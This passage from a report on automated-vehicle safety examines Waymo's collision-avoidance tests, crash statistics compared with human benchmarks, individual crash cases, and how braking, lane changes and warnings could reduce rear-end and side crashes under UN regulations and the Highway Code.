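Slowing down early prevented more crashes than reacting fast did. The software avoided only two more crashes than the NIEON driver, a model of a perfectly attentive human, which is too few to measure its advantage precisely. The advantage is clearer in how hard the remaining impacts were. Across the 16 conflicts, the software removed 93 percent of the risk of serious injury and the NIEON driver removed 84 percent, so the software left less than half as much risk. The software did better mainly because it responded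 sooner. In three of its six crashes, the NIEON driver had not begun to brake or steer before impact.

On these figures, a standard based on an always attentive human would require nearly as much of a car as one based on the car's full abilities, at least for danger from the front and side. A standard based on an ordinary careful driver might require much less, but the comparison can't show the size of the difference because it doesn't test how many of the 20 early cases such a driver would have handled as smoothly.

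Scanlon and colleagues published the comparison through the engineering body SAE in April 2026, with the same results as their 2022 version. The simulations used software from 2021, and current software may do better.

### Waymo's collision-avoidance tests

Sixteen conflicts are far too few to decide whether a car is ready for the road. Before Waymo starts driverless service in a new area, it tests the software on a much larger set of emergencies, all started by other road users. Kusano and colleagues describe the set for San Francisco and central Phoenix, which contained more than 13,000 scenarios. Just under half involved a pedestrian or cyclist, and the rest another vehicle.

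Engineers acted out many of these scenarios on a closed track, using dummies where a person would have been in danger, and recorded what the sensors detected. They then ran new software on the recordings in simulation, where they could also make the other road user move faster or come closer. For scenarios too dangerous to stage, they simulated the sensor data as well. To check the simulator, they repeated about 70 scenarios on the track with a real car and the same software, and looked for signs that the simulator undercounted collisions.

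The scenarios fall into 35 groups, such as vehicles cutting across from the side. In each group, the software must have no more collisions than the NIEON driver, and no more that are likely to injure someone seriously. Good results with cars therefore can't offset bad ones with cyclists. The NIEON driver reacts faster in the scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists, so the software must do better there to pass. The software met the standard, but Kusano and colleagues do not report by how much.

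The engineers also checked their set of scenarios for gaps. They used cases from test driving in which the person behind the wheel had taken over and later simulation predicted a collision if they had not. Someone else had started the conflict in 419 of these cases, and 106 of those were of a kind the set did not cover. Many of the 106 involved vehicles leaving driveways or parking spaces in unusual ways. The engineers added scenarios for the missing kinds, but one in four is a large share to miss for a set they had compiled systematically from crash records and years of driving.

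The tests give little weight to danger from behind. The collision count excludes impacts that affect only the rear of the car or occur while it is standing still. Kusano and colleagues argue that this makes no difference, because the software and the NIEON driver would fare the same in such crashes. That is true of a NIEON driver that only brakes or swerves in response to conflicts ahead and beside it. But because of the exclusion, a car that learned to escape a speeding driver behind it would score no better on the collision count. The injury count does not exclude these impacts.

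The tests also don't measure some of the consequences of avoiding a crash. A car that brakes hard or changes lanes may be hit by someone who had no part in the original conflict. In principle, software could pass a test by braking so sharply that the driver behind hits the car. Kusano and colleagues leave this risk out because estimating it would require predicting how other drivers react.

### Waymo's crashes on the road

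By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver, enough to compare many kinds of crash directly. Waymo uses police records from the same counties to calculate how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. This benchmark excludes freeways and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. For injury crashes, Waymo also raises the benchmark to allow for the estimated 32 percent that are not reported to the police.

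On this basis, its cars had about 180 injury crashes instead of the 1,020 or so that human drivers would have had (82 percent fewer). They had three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, against a benchmark of about 58. They had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians instead of 93 (93 percent fewer) and 9 with cyclists instead of 65 (86 percent fewer). At intersections, they had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles instead of 404 (96 percent fewer).

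Front-to-rear crashes fell much less, by 48 percent, from 169 to 88. They make up about a sixth of injury crashes in the human benchmark but nearly half of Waymo's.

These figures include crashes that a driver starts and crashes that others start, but arithmetic can roughly separate them. In every two-vehicle crash, one driver starts it and the other responds, so human drivers on average start half of the two-vehicle crashes they are in. A car that never started a crash, but was no better than a human at avoiding crashes started by others, would have about half as many crashes as the benchmark.

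| Injury crashes between vehicles | Human benchmark | Half the benchmark | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| At intersections | 404 | 202 | 15 |
| Side to side, such as sideswipes | 68 | 34 | 12 |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 85 | 88 |

Waymo's cars had far fewer injury crashes at intersections than obeying the rules alone could explain. They must also avoid most of the crashes that other drivers start there, make them too minor to injure anyone, or get into fewer such conflicts. The Chandler simulations make the first two explanations plausible.

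Front-to-rear crashes show no sign of any such benefit. Waymo's published table does not separate crashes in which its car was struck from those in which it struck another vehicle. But in the crash reports that others have examined, the Waymo was nearly always the car in front. If that is also true of these 88 crashes, people run into the back of a Waymo and cause an injury about as often as they do with a human-driven car. Nearly all of the 48 percent reduction would then come from Waymo's cars not running into other vehicles. The pattern is the same for front-to-rear crashes in which an airbag went off. The benchmark is 57, half of that is about 29, and Waymo had 34.

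The estimate is rough, partly because a car in a pile-up can both hit another car and be hit. It also depends on the correction for unreported crashes. Without that correction, the front-to-rear benchmark would be about 115 and the reduction only 23 percent, while the reduction at intersections would still be about 95 percent. The benchmark also does not adjust for time of day. Crash rates are higher late at night, when a robotaxi may be on the road more than the average private car.

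Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its car, because police records count human drivers' crashes the same way. This allows a fair comparison of crash rates but omits some relevant harm. The pickup truck that fell from the road near the Golden Gate Bridge does not count, since nothing hit the stopped Waymo. If the automated car at the red light moved over and the driver on the phone hit someone on the crossing street, that crash would not count either, and the figures alone would make moving over look like a success.

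### An outside count of police-reportable crashes

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It started with 1,692 reports that companies had filed with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. It was left with 736 crashes after removing duplicates, incidents on private land or with the automation off, and events that were not really crashes, such as running over small debris.

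Most of these were too minor to compare with human crashes in police records. Three researchers therefore read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. If no two of them agreed, they settled the case by discussion. They counted 159 crashes, including the doubtful ones. Of these, 64 involved Waymos with nobody driving, which covered about 50 million miles.

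The table compares these 64 crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance, at the rates in the study. A rate ratio of 0.60 means 40 percent fewer crashes, and a ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 64 | 203 | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40) |
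| Struck from behind, two vehicles | 13 | 22 | 0.60 (0.35 to 1.03) |
| Striking the vehicle ahead, two vehicles | 2 | 22 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.37) |
| Side impacts and angled crashes | 23 | 59 | 0.39 (0.26 to 0.59) |

Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often than human drivers did, a statistically clear difference. They were struck from behind 40 percent less often, but with only 13 crashes, the true figure could be anywhere from 65 percent less often to 3 percent more often. The study therefore does not establish that people hit Waymo's cars from behind less often than they hit other vehicles. Its result is also compatible with the rough estimate, based on Waymo's own figures, that there is hardly any difference.

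Even if the 40 percent is real, it may come from smooth braking and a longer gap to the vehicle ahead, which would give the driver behind more time to react, rather than from the cars getting out of anyone's way. Slower streets could also explain part of it. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes, although the limit was unknown for almost a quarter of the human drivers' crashes. Nobody publishes the miles driven on each kind of road, which researchers would need to separate these explanations.

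The results for side impacts and angled crashes are less impressive than Waymo's figures for intersections. A car that never started a crash would still be in about 29, half of the expected 59, so Waymo's 23 is only slightly better. The two sources measure different things, though. Teoh and colleagues include crashes that only damaged vehicles, and braking just before an unavoidable impact turns some injury crashes into damage-only ones. Waymo has also driven more than four-fifths of its miles since their study period ended, with newer software. Still, the contrast is a reason not to treat the 96 percent as the share of other people's errors that the car can keep from causing a crash.

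Waymo's overall crash rate was 76 percent below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 percent below it in San Francisco. Part of the difference between the two cities may arise because police in Arizona record crashes with as little as $300 of damage, compared with $1,000 in California. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly above the human rate, but that figure is based on only two crashes.

### Reading serious crashes one by one

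Rates cannot show what happened in any one crash, but the companies' reports sometimes can. The 78 serious Waymo crashes that Understanding AI reviewed, over what was probably more than 100 million miles of driving, divide as follows:

- In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The Waymo was stopped at a sign or light in 24 of these, moving in 13, giving way to someone in six, and picking up or dropping off a passenger in four. In the last, it was in a queue of stopped cars.
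- In 12, another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from some other direction. One driver cut in front of a Waymo and then reversed into it twice, apparently on purpose.
- In 12, someone ran into a moving Waymo from the front or side. Four of these were oncoming vehicles that crossed into its lane.
- In two, nothing touched the Waymo.
- In four, the responsibility was mixed or unclear.

No Waymo rear-ended another vehicle in any of the 78 crashes. Understanding AI concludes that Waymo probably could not have prevented most of them.

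That conclusion is reasonable if the car is compared with an ordinary careful driver, but less secure if it is judged by what it could have done with everything its sensors detected. Waymo wrote the reports, and a sentence saying that a car hit the Waymo from behind at a light does not show when the Waymo first detected that car or whether the next lane was empty. The conclusion is most doubtful for the 13 crashes in which the Waymo was moving when it was hit, because a moving car has more ways to make room than one boxed in at a light.

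In two of the four mixed cases, it can be hard to judge whether the car did enough to avoid the crash, even with a fuller account. In Santa Monica, a Waymo hit a child near a primary school after braking from 17 mph to 6. Waymo says that a human could not have stopped as quickly. But it was school drop-off time, and the car was 40 feet outside a 15 mph zone, so a careful driver might already have been going more slowly. In Palo Alto, a Waymo turning right stopped in a pedestrian crossing to let a cyclist pass. The cyclist, who had entered against a red light, rode into its side. The crash might not have happened if the Waymo had kept going.

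### Drunk drivers, empty cars and missing miles

The human benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired, texting or driving aggressively. It is the right benchmark for measuring whether replacing human drivers makes the roads safer, but beating it does not show that a car matches a competent and careful driver, which is the standard regulators ask about. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for drivers who are sober and watching the road, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

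In a study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, covering 25 million miles, injury claims were 92 percent lower for Waymo's cars than for human drivers in general, and 90 percent lower than for drivers of recent models, which have better safety equipment and fewer claims. But these are claims by other people against the car's insurer, which normally pays only if the car was at fault. They are good evidence that Waymo's cars cause few crashes, but they show almost nothing about how many crashes started by others the cars could have avoided.

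Empty cars also distort the comparison. A human-driven car always has at least one person inside who could be hurt, but 31 of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS study had nobody inside. Of those 31 crashes, 25 caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 with people in the Waymo. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, and that airbag deployments, which do not depend on whether the car is occupied, also fell by 82 percent. This is a good answer for crashes in general, but a weaker one for hits from behind, where the people who hurt their necks are often in the struck car. Waymo would probably have had more than 88 front-to-rear injury crashes if every car had carried a passenger.

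Hardly any of this can yet be compared with other companies' cars. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that American companies must report crashes but not miles, and that only Waymo voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage. When mileage is unknown, a low crash count may only mean that a company's cars have driven very little.

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had 41 police-reportable crashes with nobody driving before it stopped in October 2023. Side impacts made up 29 percent of these crashes and 17 percent of Waymo's, while front-to-rear crashes made up 17 percent of Cruise's and 30 percent of Waymo's. These percentages could mean that Cruise was worse at avoiding cars that crossed its path, or that it was hit from behind less often.

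Other American fleets are smaller and report even less. According to Understanding AI, between August 2025 and mid-March 2026 Zoox reported five injury crashes, May Mobility, which runs automated shuttles, reported two, and Tesla reported none. Tesla also redacts the descriptions of its crashes, so outsiders can't tell who started them. In China, Apollo Go had driven more than 118 million miles without a driver by February 2026, enough for a serious comparison with Waymo. But the Chinese government publishes no crash data, and the transport researcher Steven Shladover says its censors remove posts about automated car crashes.

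Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require every company to report its miles by month and place, and to describe damage and injuries in standard terms. This would show whether other companies' cars avoid as many crashes as Waymo's. To judge whether a particular crash was avoidable, an investigator would also need to know when the car first detected the vehicle that hit it and how much room the car had to move, but Teoh and colleagues don't ask for this data.

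## What a car can do about fast or erratic traffic behind it

Waymo's cars improve on human drivers least in front-to-rear crashes. *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that damage was most often at the rear in 322 Californian crashes of cars in automated mode. What the car in front can do depends on whether the driver behind is following too closely, approaching too fast, weaving or failing to stop.

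### A tailgater

Under the British Highway Code, drivers on fast roads should leave a gap of at least two seconds to the vehicle ahead. A driver who is being followed much more closely than that should not obstruct an attempt to pass, should never speed up while being overtaken, and should pull in where it is safe if a queue has formed. If the tailgater stays close behind, the main danger is that the car in front will have to brake.

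How hard an automated car can safely brake with a tailgater behind it depends on the gap between them and the distance each needs to stop. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, and the tailgater takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². The tailgater needs 58.6 metres to stop. If the gap is 20 metres, the automated car must take at least 38.6 metres to stop, so it can brake at no more than 5.2 m/s². It could stop in 25 metres by braking at 8 m/s², so it needs about 14 metres of extra road ahead to avoid being hit from behind.

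| Tailgater's gap | Hardest braking that avoids a crash | Extra room needed ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m (1.5 s) | 7.0 m/s² | 4 m |
| 20 m (1.0 s) | 5.2 m/s² | 14 m |
| 10 m (0.5 s) | 3.9 m/s² | 26 m |

An automated car can add 14 metres to the gap ahead by driving 1 m/s slower than the car in front for 14 seconds, which a tailgater would hardly notice. However, other drivers may move into the space, and the extra room helps only with hazards that the car sees early. If a child runs out 25 metres ahead, the car must brake as hard as it can, whoever is behind.

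A car can be hit from behind even when it stops cautiously. Metzger (2026), in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, describes a Waymo that gave way to a pedestrian and was then hit by the car behind. Police cited the driver of that car for following too closely.

*A Study of the Minimum Safe Distance* (Yimer, Wen and colleagues, 2020) simulated a human driver following an automated car that makes an emergency stop, and concluded that a two-second gap is enough only up to 45 km/h. But the model counts only the distance the automated car travels during its reaction time of 0.02 seconds, as if it then stopped dead. If the car brakes at 8 m/s², a driver with the reaction time and braking in the table can avoid hitting it from a two-second gap even at 130 km/h. The result is a fair warning about following a car that hits something solid, but it greatly overstates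 the danger of ordinary hard braking.

Where there is another lane, the car can solve the problem by moving over. The tailgater may lose patience and pull into that lane at the same moment, so the car should signal well before it moves and give up the manoeuvre if the tailgater goes first.

### A much faster car in the same lane

A car that comes up fast from behind is harder to deal with, because it leaves less time to react and its driver may be about to change lanes. The Highway Code's general advice is to use the mirrors often, keep to the left-hand lane except when overtaking, and hold a steady course when someone is passing. Speeding up helps little, and a car already at the speed limit would have to break the law to do it.

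Just before 1 a.m. on 13 May 2024, a Waymo with a test driver was following a box truck on the 10 Freeway in Los Angeles. Platform Aeronaut's copy of Waymo's report to NHTSA gives the Waymo's speed as 34 mph. A passenger car approached from behind at about 86 mph in a 65 mph zone, according to a Waymo statement summarised by The Machine Record, a public register of incidents involving commercial robots. The car had partly entered the lane to the left when its front right corner hit the Waymo's rear left corner. The car then hit the central barrier. Both drivers were hurt. The highway patrol believed that speed was a factor but could not say which vehicle was at fault.

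The closing speed was about 52 mph, or 23 m/s, so a clear view of 200 metres would have given the Waymo 8.6 seconds. A calm lane change takes nearly that long. *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018) sets rules for systems that change lanes when a human driver operates the indicator. The indicator must flash for at least three seconds before the car starts to cross the line, and a passenger car must then cross in less than five. To complete an eight-second lane change in time, the Waymo would have had to start when the other car was about 185 metres behind. At that distance, the other driver could still have slowed to the Waymo's speed by braking at only 1.4 m/s², so there was not yet any sign that they wouldn't.

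The Waymo would therefore have had to move before it had good evidence of danger. That can still be sensible, because changing into an empty lane at night has almost no downside and makes room for the other driver even if they are paying attention.

A late swerve is riskier. A moving car that can accelerate sideways at 3 m/s² needs about 1.9 seconds to shift two metres, including a delay of 0.3 seconds. That is roughly the time left before impact when the driver behind would have to brake at 6 m/s² to avoid a crash. But that driver will probably swerve too. In Los Angeles the other car went left, so the Waymo might have avoided the crash by swerving right, but swerving left would have put it directly in the other car's path.

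Holding a steady course at a legal speed doesn't guarantee safety either. In one of the contacts that Schwall and colleagues listed for 2019, a car going 23 mph over the speed limit hit a Waymo from behind while the Waymo was travelling straight at the limit.

### Not moving into a fast car's path

People disagree about whether a car must get out of a speeding driver's way, but on all four views it must not move into that driver's path. A car that changes lanes too close in front of another creates the danger itself. The Highway Code likewise requires drivers to make sure, before changing lanes, that they will not force anyone else to change course or speed.

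Regulation 79 turns this into a distance. The lane change is too dangerous if the approaching driver would have to brake harder than 3 m/s², starting 0.4 seconds after the manoeuvre begins, to keep a gap of one second. For an approaching car at speed $v_r$ and a lane-changing car at speed $v_f$, the smallest permitted gap is

$$S = (v_r - v_f)\,t_B + \frac{(v_r - v_f)^2}{2a} + v_f\,t_G$$

where $t_B$ is 0.4 seconds, $a$ is 3 m/s² and $t_G$ is 1 second. The gap closes by the amount of the first term before the approaching driver brakes, and by the amount of the second during the braking. The third is the gap that must remain.

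A car travelling at 80 km/h (22.2 m/s) needs a gap of 60 metres to move in front of one travelling at 130 km/h (36.1 m/s). This is the sum of the three terms, which are 5.6, 32.2 and 22.2 metres.

United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping on motorways, uses the same formula but allows for more cases. The approaching driver gets 1.4 seconds before having to brake, unless the automated car has already been drifting towards the line for a second with the whole width of the approaching vehicle in view. If the car detects no vehicle behind it, it must assume that one is just beyond the range of its rear sensors, travelling at 30 km/h over the limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. The rules are looser when the system must bring the car to a safe stop, for instance after a fault.

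| Situation, with the automated car at 80 km/h | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| Car behind at 130 km/h, 0.4 s before braking | 60 m |
| The same, 1.4 s before braking | 74 m |
| The same, 0.4 s, moving to a slower lane for a safe stop | 43 m |
| No car detected, speed limit of 130 km/h | 113 m of clear view |

These gaps are much shorter than the safe distances in RSS. With the parameters from the red-light scene and a front car that can brake at 8 m/s², RSS would require 188 metres in the first case instead of 60. RSS assumes that the lane-changing car might brake to a stop straight afterwards, while the UN formula assumes that it keeps its speed. A car that relies on the UN gap must therefore avoid braking hard just after changing lanes.

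Regulation 79 also underestimates how hard a driver approaching at more than 130 km/h would have to brake, because it treats their speed as 130 km/h. A driver doing 160 km/h, 60 metres behind, would have to brake at about 8.5 m/s² to keep the one-second gap, which is close to the limit of what tyres can do on a dry road.

Regulation 157 has no such cap for vehicles the automated car has detected, but the speed it assumes for undetected ones can still be too low. Schwall and colleagues describe a simulated collision in which a Waymo moved sideways in front of a car travelling more than 30 mph (48 km/h) above the limit. On German motorways without a limit, a car may legally approach at 200 km/h, and the formula then requires a gap of 221 metres. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025), the UN's vehicle-rules forum has since allowed ordinary automated lane changes only on roads where the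 car can judge the speed of traffic approaching from behind and cope with it. All 37 parties present voted in favour.

If the rule for changing lanes is too strict, a car that cannot find a permitted gap has to stay in its lane, perhaps behind a truck at half the speed limit, while fast traffic approaches from behind. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Germany once objected that the Regulation 79 formula requires gaps that do not usually occur in some traffic, and proposed letting manufacturers write their own formula based on the same safety principle.

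### A car weaving between lanes

Under the Highway Code, drivers should not respond to bad driving by driving badly, and should drop back to restore a two-second gap if someone overtakes and pulls in front of them. An automated car can likewise stay in its lane and slow gently for a weaving car.

A lane change takes several seconds, and in that time the automated car may close the gap that a driver weaving through traffic behind it is aiming for. Slowing slightly opens a gap in front of the car without closing one beside it. But if the car slows too much, it becomes another obstacle for the weaving driver to swerve around.

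A crash in Scottsdale, Arizona, in June 2026 shows that a reasonable guess about which way to dodge can be badly wrong. According to Waymo's report, which The Machine Record reproduces, a Waymo had stopped at a red light at 2:53 a.m., in the right-hand of two left-turn lanes. An SUV travelling at high speed cut left across two lanes into the Waymo's lane, then steered right as it came up behind. The front left of the SUV hit the rear right of the Waymo, and an ambulance took the SUV's driver to hospital with serious injuries. While the SUV was cutting left, moving left would have looked like the Waymo's worst choice. But because the SUV then steered right, moving left might have avoided the crash, and moving right would have put the Waymo directly in front of the SUV.

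Some drivers move erratically on purpose. In another of the simulated collisions from 2019, a driver swerved in front of a Waymo and braked hard with nothing ahead, which Schwall and colleagues considered consistent with hostile intent. The Waymo braked fully and would have touched the other car at a relative speed of 1 mph. In four more, someone tried to pass a Waymo on the right while it was slowing and indicating to turn right. The test driver took over each time, but the simulation predicted that the Waymo would otherwise have turned into the passing car. A car with sensors on every side should at least wait for such a driver to pass.

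The aftermath is easier to avoid, because the danger is then ahead of the car. In May 2026 an out-of-control car hit a wall on the 10 Freeway in Los Angeles and stopped across the path of a Waymo, which steered around it. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, blamed street racing and said the Waymo had detected the situation early and "maneuvered defensively", according to ABC7's *Waymo driverless car avoids crash on 10 Freeway in LA, video shows* (2026). The video demonstrates well what the system can do, but a company naturally publishes its successes.

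### A driver who does not slow for a queue

In April 2026 a Waymo in the left-hand lane of a Los Angeles freeway slowed to a stop behind a queue, and a passenger car rear-ended it, according to the copy of the report on Platform Aeronaut. The car in front has the least room to move in this kind of crash, so it can do more before it stops than afterwards.

The Highway Code advises drivers to brake early and lightly, leave enough space to manoeuvre in slow traffic, and use hazard lights on a motorway to warn drivers behind of an obstruction ahead. Early braking gives the driver behind a longer warning. A car stopping from 20 m/s shows its brake lights for ten seconds if it brakes at 2 m/s², and for five if it brakes at 4 m/s². But with lighter braking, the car also spends longer moving slowly in fast traffic, so on an open road it should probably use its hazard lights too.

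Leaving space in front helps a stopped car even if it is hit from behind. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s hits a stationary car of the same weight, the two move off together at 10 m/s, and the front car's brakes alone slow the pair at 4 m/s². If the front car had stopped 3 metres behind the next vehicle, it hits that vehicle at 8.7 m/s. If it had left 10 metres, it hits at 4.5 m/s. The extra space also gives the front car room to steer onto the shoulder.

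Stopping is more dangerous when the driver behind has no reason to expect it. In December 2025, according to Platform Aeronaut, a Waymo in Los Angeles entered a junction on a yellow light, then slowed beside a traffic island for a red light just beyond. It collided with the car behind, whose driver may well have expected both cars to go straight through. An automated car that knows the road layout could avoid this by stopping at the first light whenever it can do so gently.

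### Moving off at the red light

This problem is hardest for a car waiting at a red light, because the car is stationary and other traffic has the right of way ahead. In September 2026 a Waymo in Atlanta was waiting in a left-turn lane when a passenger car moved into the lane and hit it from behind. A passenger in the Waymo alleged a moderate injury, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*.

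An attentive driver approaching a stopped automated car at 20 m/s, and willing to brake at 6 m/s², can start braking as late as 33 metres away and still stop in time. Suppose the automated car waits until the other car is that close, takes 0.3 seconds to start moving and accelerates straight ahead at 3 m/s². If the other driver doesn't brake, the cars still collide about 1.8 seconds later. By then the automated car has moved 3.5 metres, and the closing speed has fallen from 20 m/s to about 15 m/s. Moving earlier helps more, but more of the drivers approaching at that point would have stopped anyway.

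| Other car's distance when the waiting car decides to go | Braking that would still stop the other car | Distance the waiting car moves before impact | Closing speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 m | 6.0 m/s² | 3.5 m | 15 m/s |
| 50 m | 4.0 m/s² | 12 m | 12 m/s |
| 61.5 m | 3.3 m/s² | 23 m | 8 m/s |
| 73 m | 2.7 m/s² | 67 m | no impact |

If the automated car drove straight ahead to avoid the collision completely, it would have to set off while the driver behind could still stop by braking normally, and it would cross the whole junction on a red light.

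Moving at the last moment isn't clearly better than staying put. With cars of equal weight, the impact changes the waiting car's speed by 10 m/s if it stays and by about 7.7 m/s if it moves off when the other car is 33 metres away, so its passenger feels a smaller jolt. But because the car is already rolling when it is hit, it travels further. With the same braking assumptions as in the queue, it stops about 22 metres beyond its starting point, compared with about 12 if it had stayed. The extra distance could put the passenger in front of the crossing traffic.

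Steering into an empty lane takes less distance, but it still takes time because a stationary car can't move sideways. If its rear axle follows a curve with a radius of 5 metres, the car must travel nearly 5 metres to swing its tail clear. That takes about 2.1 seconds, so it must start when the other car is about 42 metres away. It ends up slanted across the next lane, with its nose about 2.5 metres further forward. An automated car could easily make a habit of stopping 3 metres short of the line, which would leave it room to do this without crossing.

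### False alarms and cheap warnings

How early the car should act depends on how often it would be wrong. Suppose one in 100,000 approaches from behind at a red light would end in a crash, and the car's prediction software catches all of these but also raises a false alarm in 0.1 percent of the others. It would raise about 100 false alarms for each correct alarm. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each approached 50 times a day, would make about 50 needless evasions a day to prevent one crash every two days.

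Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent means that only about 1 percent of alarms are right. Assuming that entering the junction always worked, it would still have to cause an equally serious crash less than once in 100 attempts to be worthwhile. It would probably cause one far more often when traffic is crossing on a green light. Moving into a lane that the sensors show to be empty might cause one only once in 10,000 attempts. That could justify 100 needless moves, if the passengers will put up with them and nobody on the crossing street is in danger.

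Warnings pass the test much more easily because they put almost nobody at risk. Suppose the automated car flashes its rear lights when the other car is 61.5 metres away, and the driver looks up from the phone and brakes at 6 m/s² after 1.5 seconds. The other car then has 31.5 metres left and needs 33 to stop, so it hits at under 5 m/s instead of 20 m/s. If the driver reacts a tenth of a second sooner, there is no crash. If we use the same invented shares as for the rear sensors, the automated car would flash needlessly about 1,000 times for each real danger. But a needless flash does little harm, so the warning would be worth giving even if only one distracted driver in five noticed it.

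UN Regulation No. 48, which covers vehicle lights, allows a car to flash its indicators rapidly to warn a driver closing from behind, but too late to be much use. At closing speeds above 30 km/h, the car may do this only in the last 1.4 seconds before the collision. At a closing speed of 20 m/s, that is 28 metres, so a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond would hit the car before braking. An automated car would need permission to signal earlier. It could also use its horn, which the Highway Code allows a stationary driver to do when another road user poses a danger, but the horn would startle uninvolved people too.

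The car can also prepare for an impact it can't avoid. Since 2013, Mercedes-Benz has sold a system called PRE-SAFE PLUS that detects when a car is about to hit from behind. It flashes the hazard lights, tightens the seat belts and, if the Mercedes is stationary, holds the brakes on. These measures don't require the car to choose a lane to move into, and the passenger feels only a tug from the belt if the alarm is false.

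### Cars that adapt to the driver behind

Some of these responses could be part of ordinary driving. In one of the simulated collisions from 2019, the Waymo braked almost to a stop in the middle of a left turn, and the car behind was going too fast and following too closely to respond. The estimated impact speed was 16 mph.

*Situation-Aware Left-Turning Connected and Automated Vehicle Operation at Signalized Intersections* (Khan and Chowdhury, 2019) presents a controller for an automated car that has to turn left across oncoming traffic from a lane it shares with drivers going straight on. A rear camera with a range of 200 metres measures the acceleration of the driver behind and the time gap between the two cars, and the software uses these to estimate the probability that the driver is aggressive. A camera at the junction reports gaps in the oncoming traffic by radio. If the software classifies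 the driver behind as aggressive, the car adjusts its speed to reach the junction during a gap, so that it can turn quickly and clear the lane.

They tested it in a simulation of a real junction in Clemson, South Carolina, with 30 runs at each of three levels of oncoming traffic. The driver behind kept to the speed limit, couldn't change lanes and braked only when very close. With the controller, this driver's abrupt braking fell by 27 percent in light and heavy oncoming traffic and by 20 percent in medium traffic, compared with following an automated car without it. The driver's average travel time also fell by 52 to 62 percent, even compared with following an automated car programmed to minimise its own travel time.

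These results don't show whether watching the driver behind helped. The comparison cars had neither the rear camera nor the radio reports about oncoming gaps, and advance notice of a gap would let a car turn sooner whoever was behind it. A fairer test would give both cars the radio and only one the rear camera.

The controller may also move risk onto other people. It is allowed to plan speeds up to 5 mph above the limit, while the comparison cars had to stay within the limit. Khan and Chowdhury also chose small safety margins around oncoming cars because smaller margins leave more gaps for turning. They report how often the driver behind braked abruptly, but not how close the turning car came to oncoming traffic. If oncoming drivers had to brake instead, the controller would be protecting an aggressive driver at the expense of careful ones.

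Its estimate of aggressiveness would also raise many false alarms, because it starts by assuming that half of all drivers are aggressive. Based on acceleration alone, it would give a driver who speeds up at 1 m/s² about a 90 percent probability of being aggressive. If only one driver in 100 were aggressive, the same evidence would give a probability of about 9 percent. A false alarm matters little if the car only responds by turning promptly in a safe gap, but it matters much more if the car speeds or accepts a smaller gap.

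Waymo's cars already make room for other vehicles in some low-speed conflicts. In April 2024, a Waymo was waiting at a red light in San Francisco when a heavy truck turned towards it. The Waymo began to reverse slowly to give the truck more space, according to the report on Platform Aeronaut. The test driver then took over, but the two vehicles still collided, with no reported injuries. The Las Vegas shuttle's software had no such response.

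### What the four views would have required

The crashes in Los Angeles, Scottsdale and Atlanta would have been treated differently under the four views, mostly because the Waymo in Los Angeles was moving.

| View | Los Angeles, moving behind a truck | Scottsdale and Atlanta, stopped at a light |
|---|---|---|
| Must not cause crashes | Nothing under the basic RSS rules; under the fifth rule, move over once the other driver fails to brake, if that prevents the crash | Nothing under the basic rules; under the fifth, move only if there is a complete escape |
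| Competent and careful driver | Watch the mirrors, and consider leaving the slow lane position early | Stay put, and warn the other driver if there is time |
| Everything its abilities allow | Move right as soon as this is safe and useful, and warn | Warn early, prepare for the impact, and move if the prediction is good enough |
| Risk-creators bear the burden | Move only if nobody in the next lane faces a serious risk | Warn, but do not enter the junction |

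The Los Angeles crash is the strongest case for a duty to act. The truck ahead kept the Waymo from speeding up, but the Waymo was travelling at about half the limit on a fast road at night, which would have given a careful human driver reason to look behind and move over. The British Columbia case, in which a judge found a timid driver partly at fault for overtaking too slowly, is similar. Whether the Waymo failed in a duty to move over depends on whether the lane to its right was free, and Waymo's report omits this.

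Scottsdale is the weakest case, because the SUV came from another lane and changed direction twice. Even a car with perfect sensors could not have known which way the driver would finally steer. The Atlanta driver also entered the lane late but seems to have changed direction only once, so a system that tracks cars in neighbouring lanes might have had time to give a warning. On the ability-based view, it should have given one even if the chance of a crash was small.
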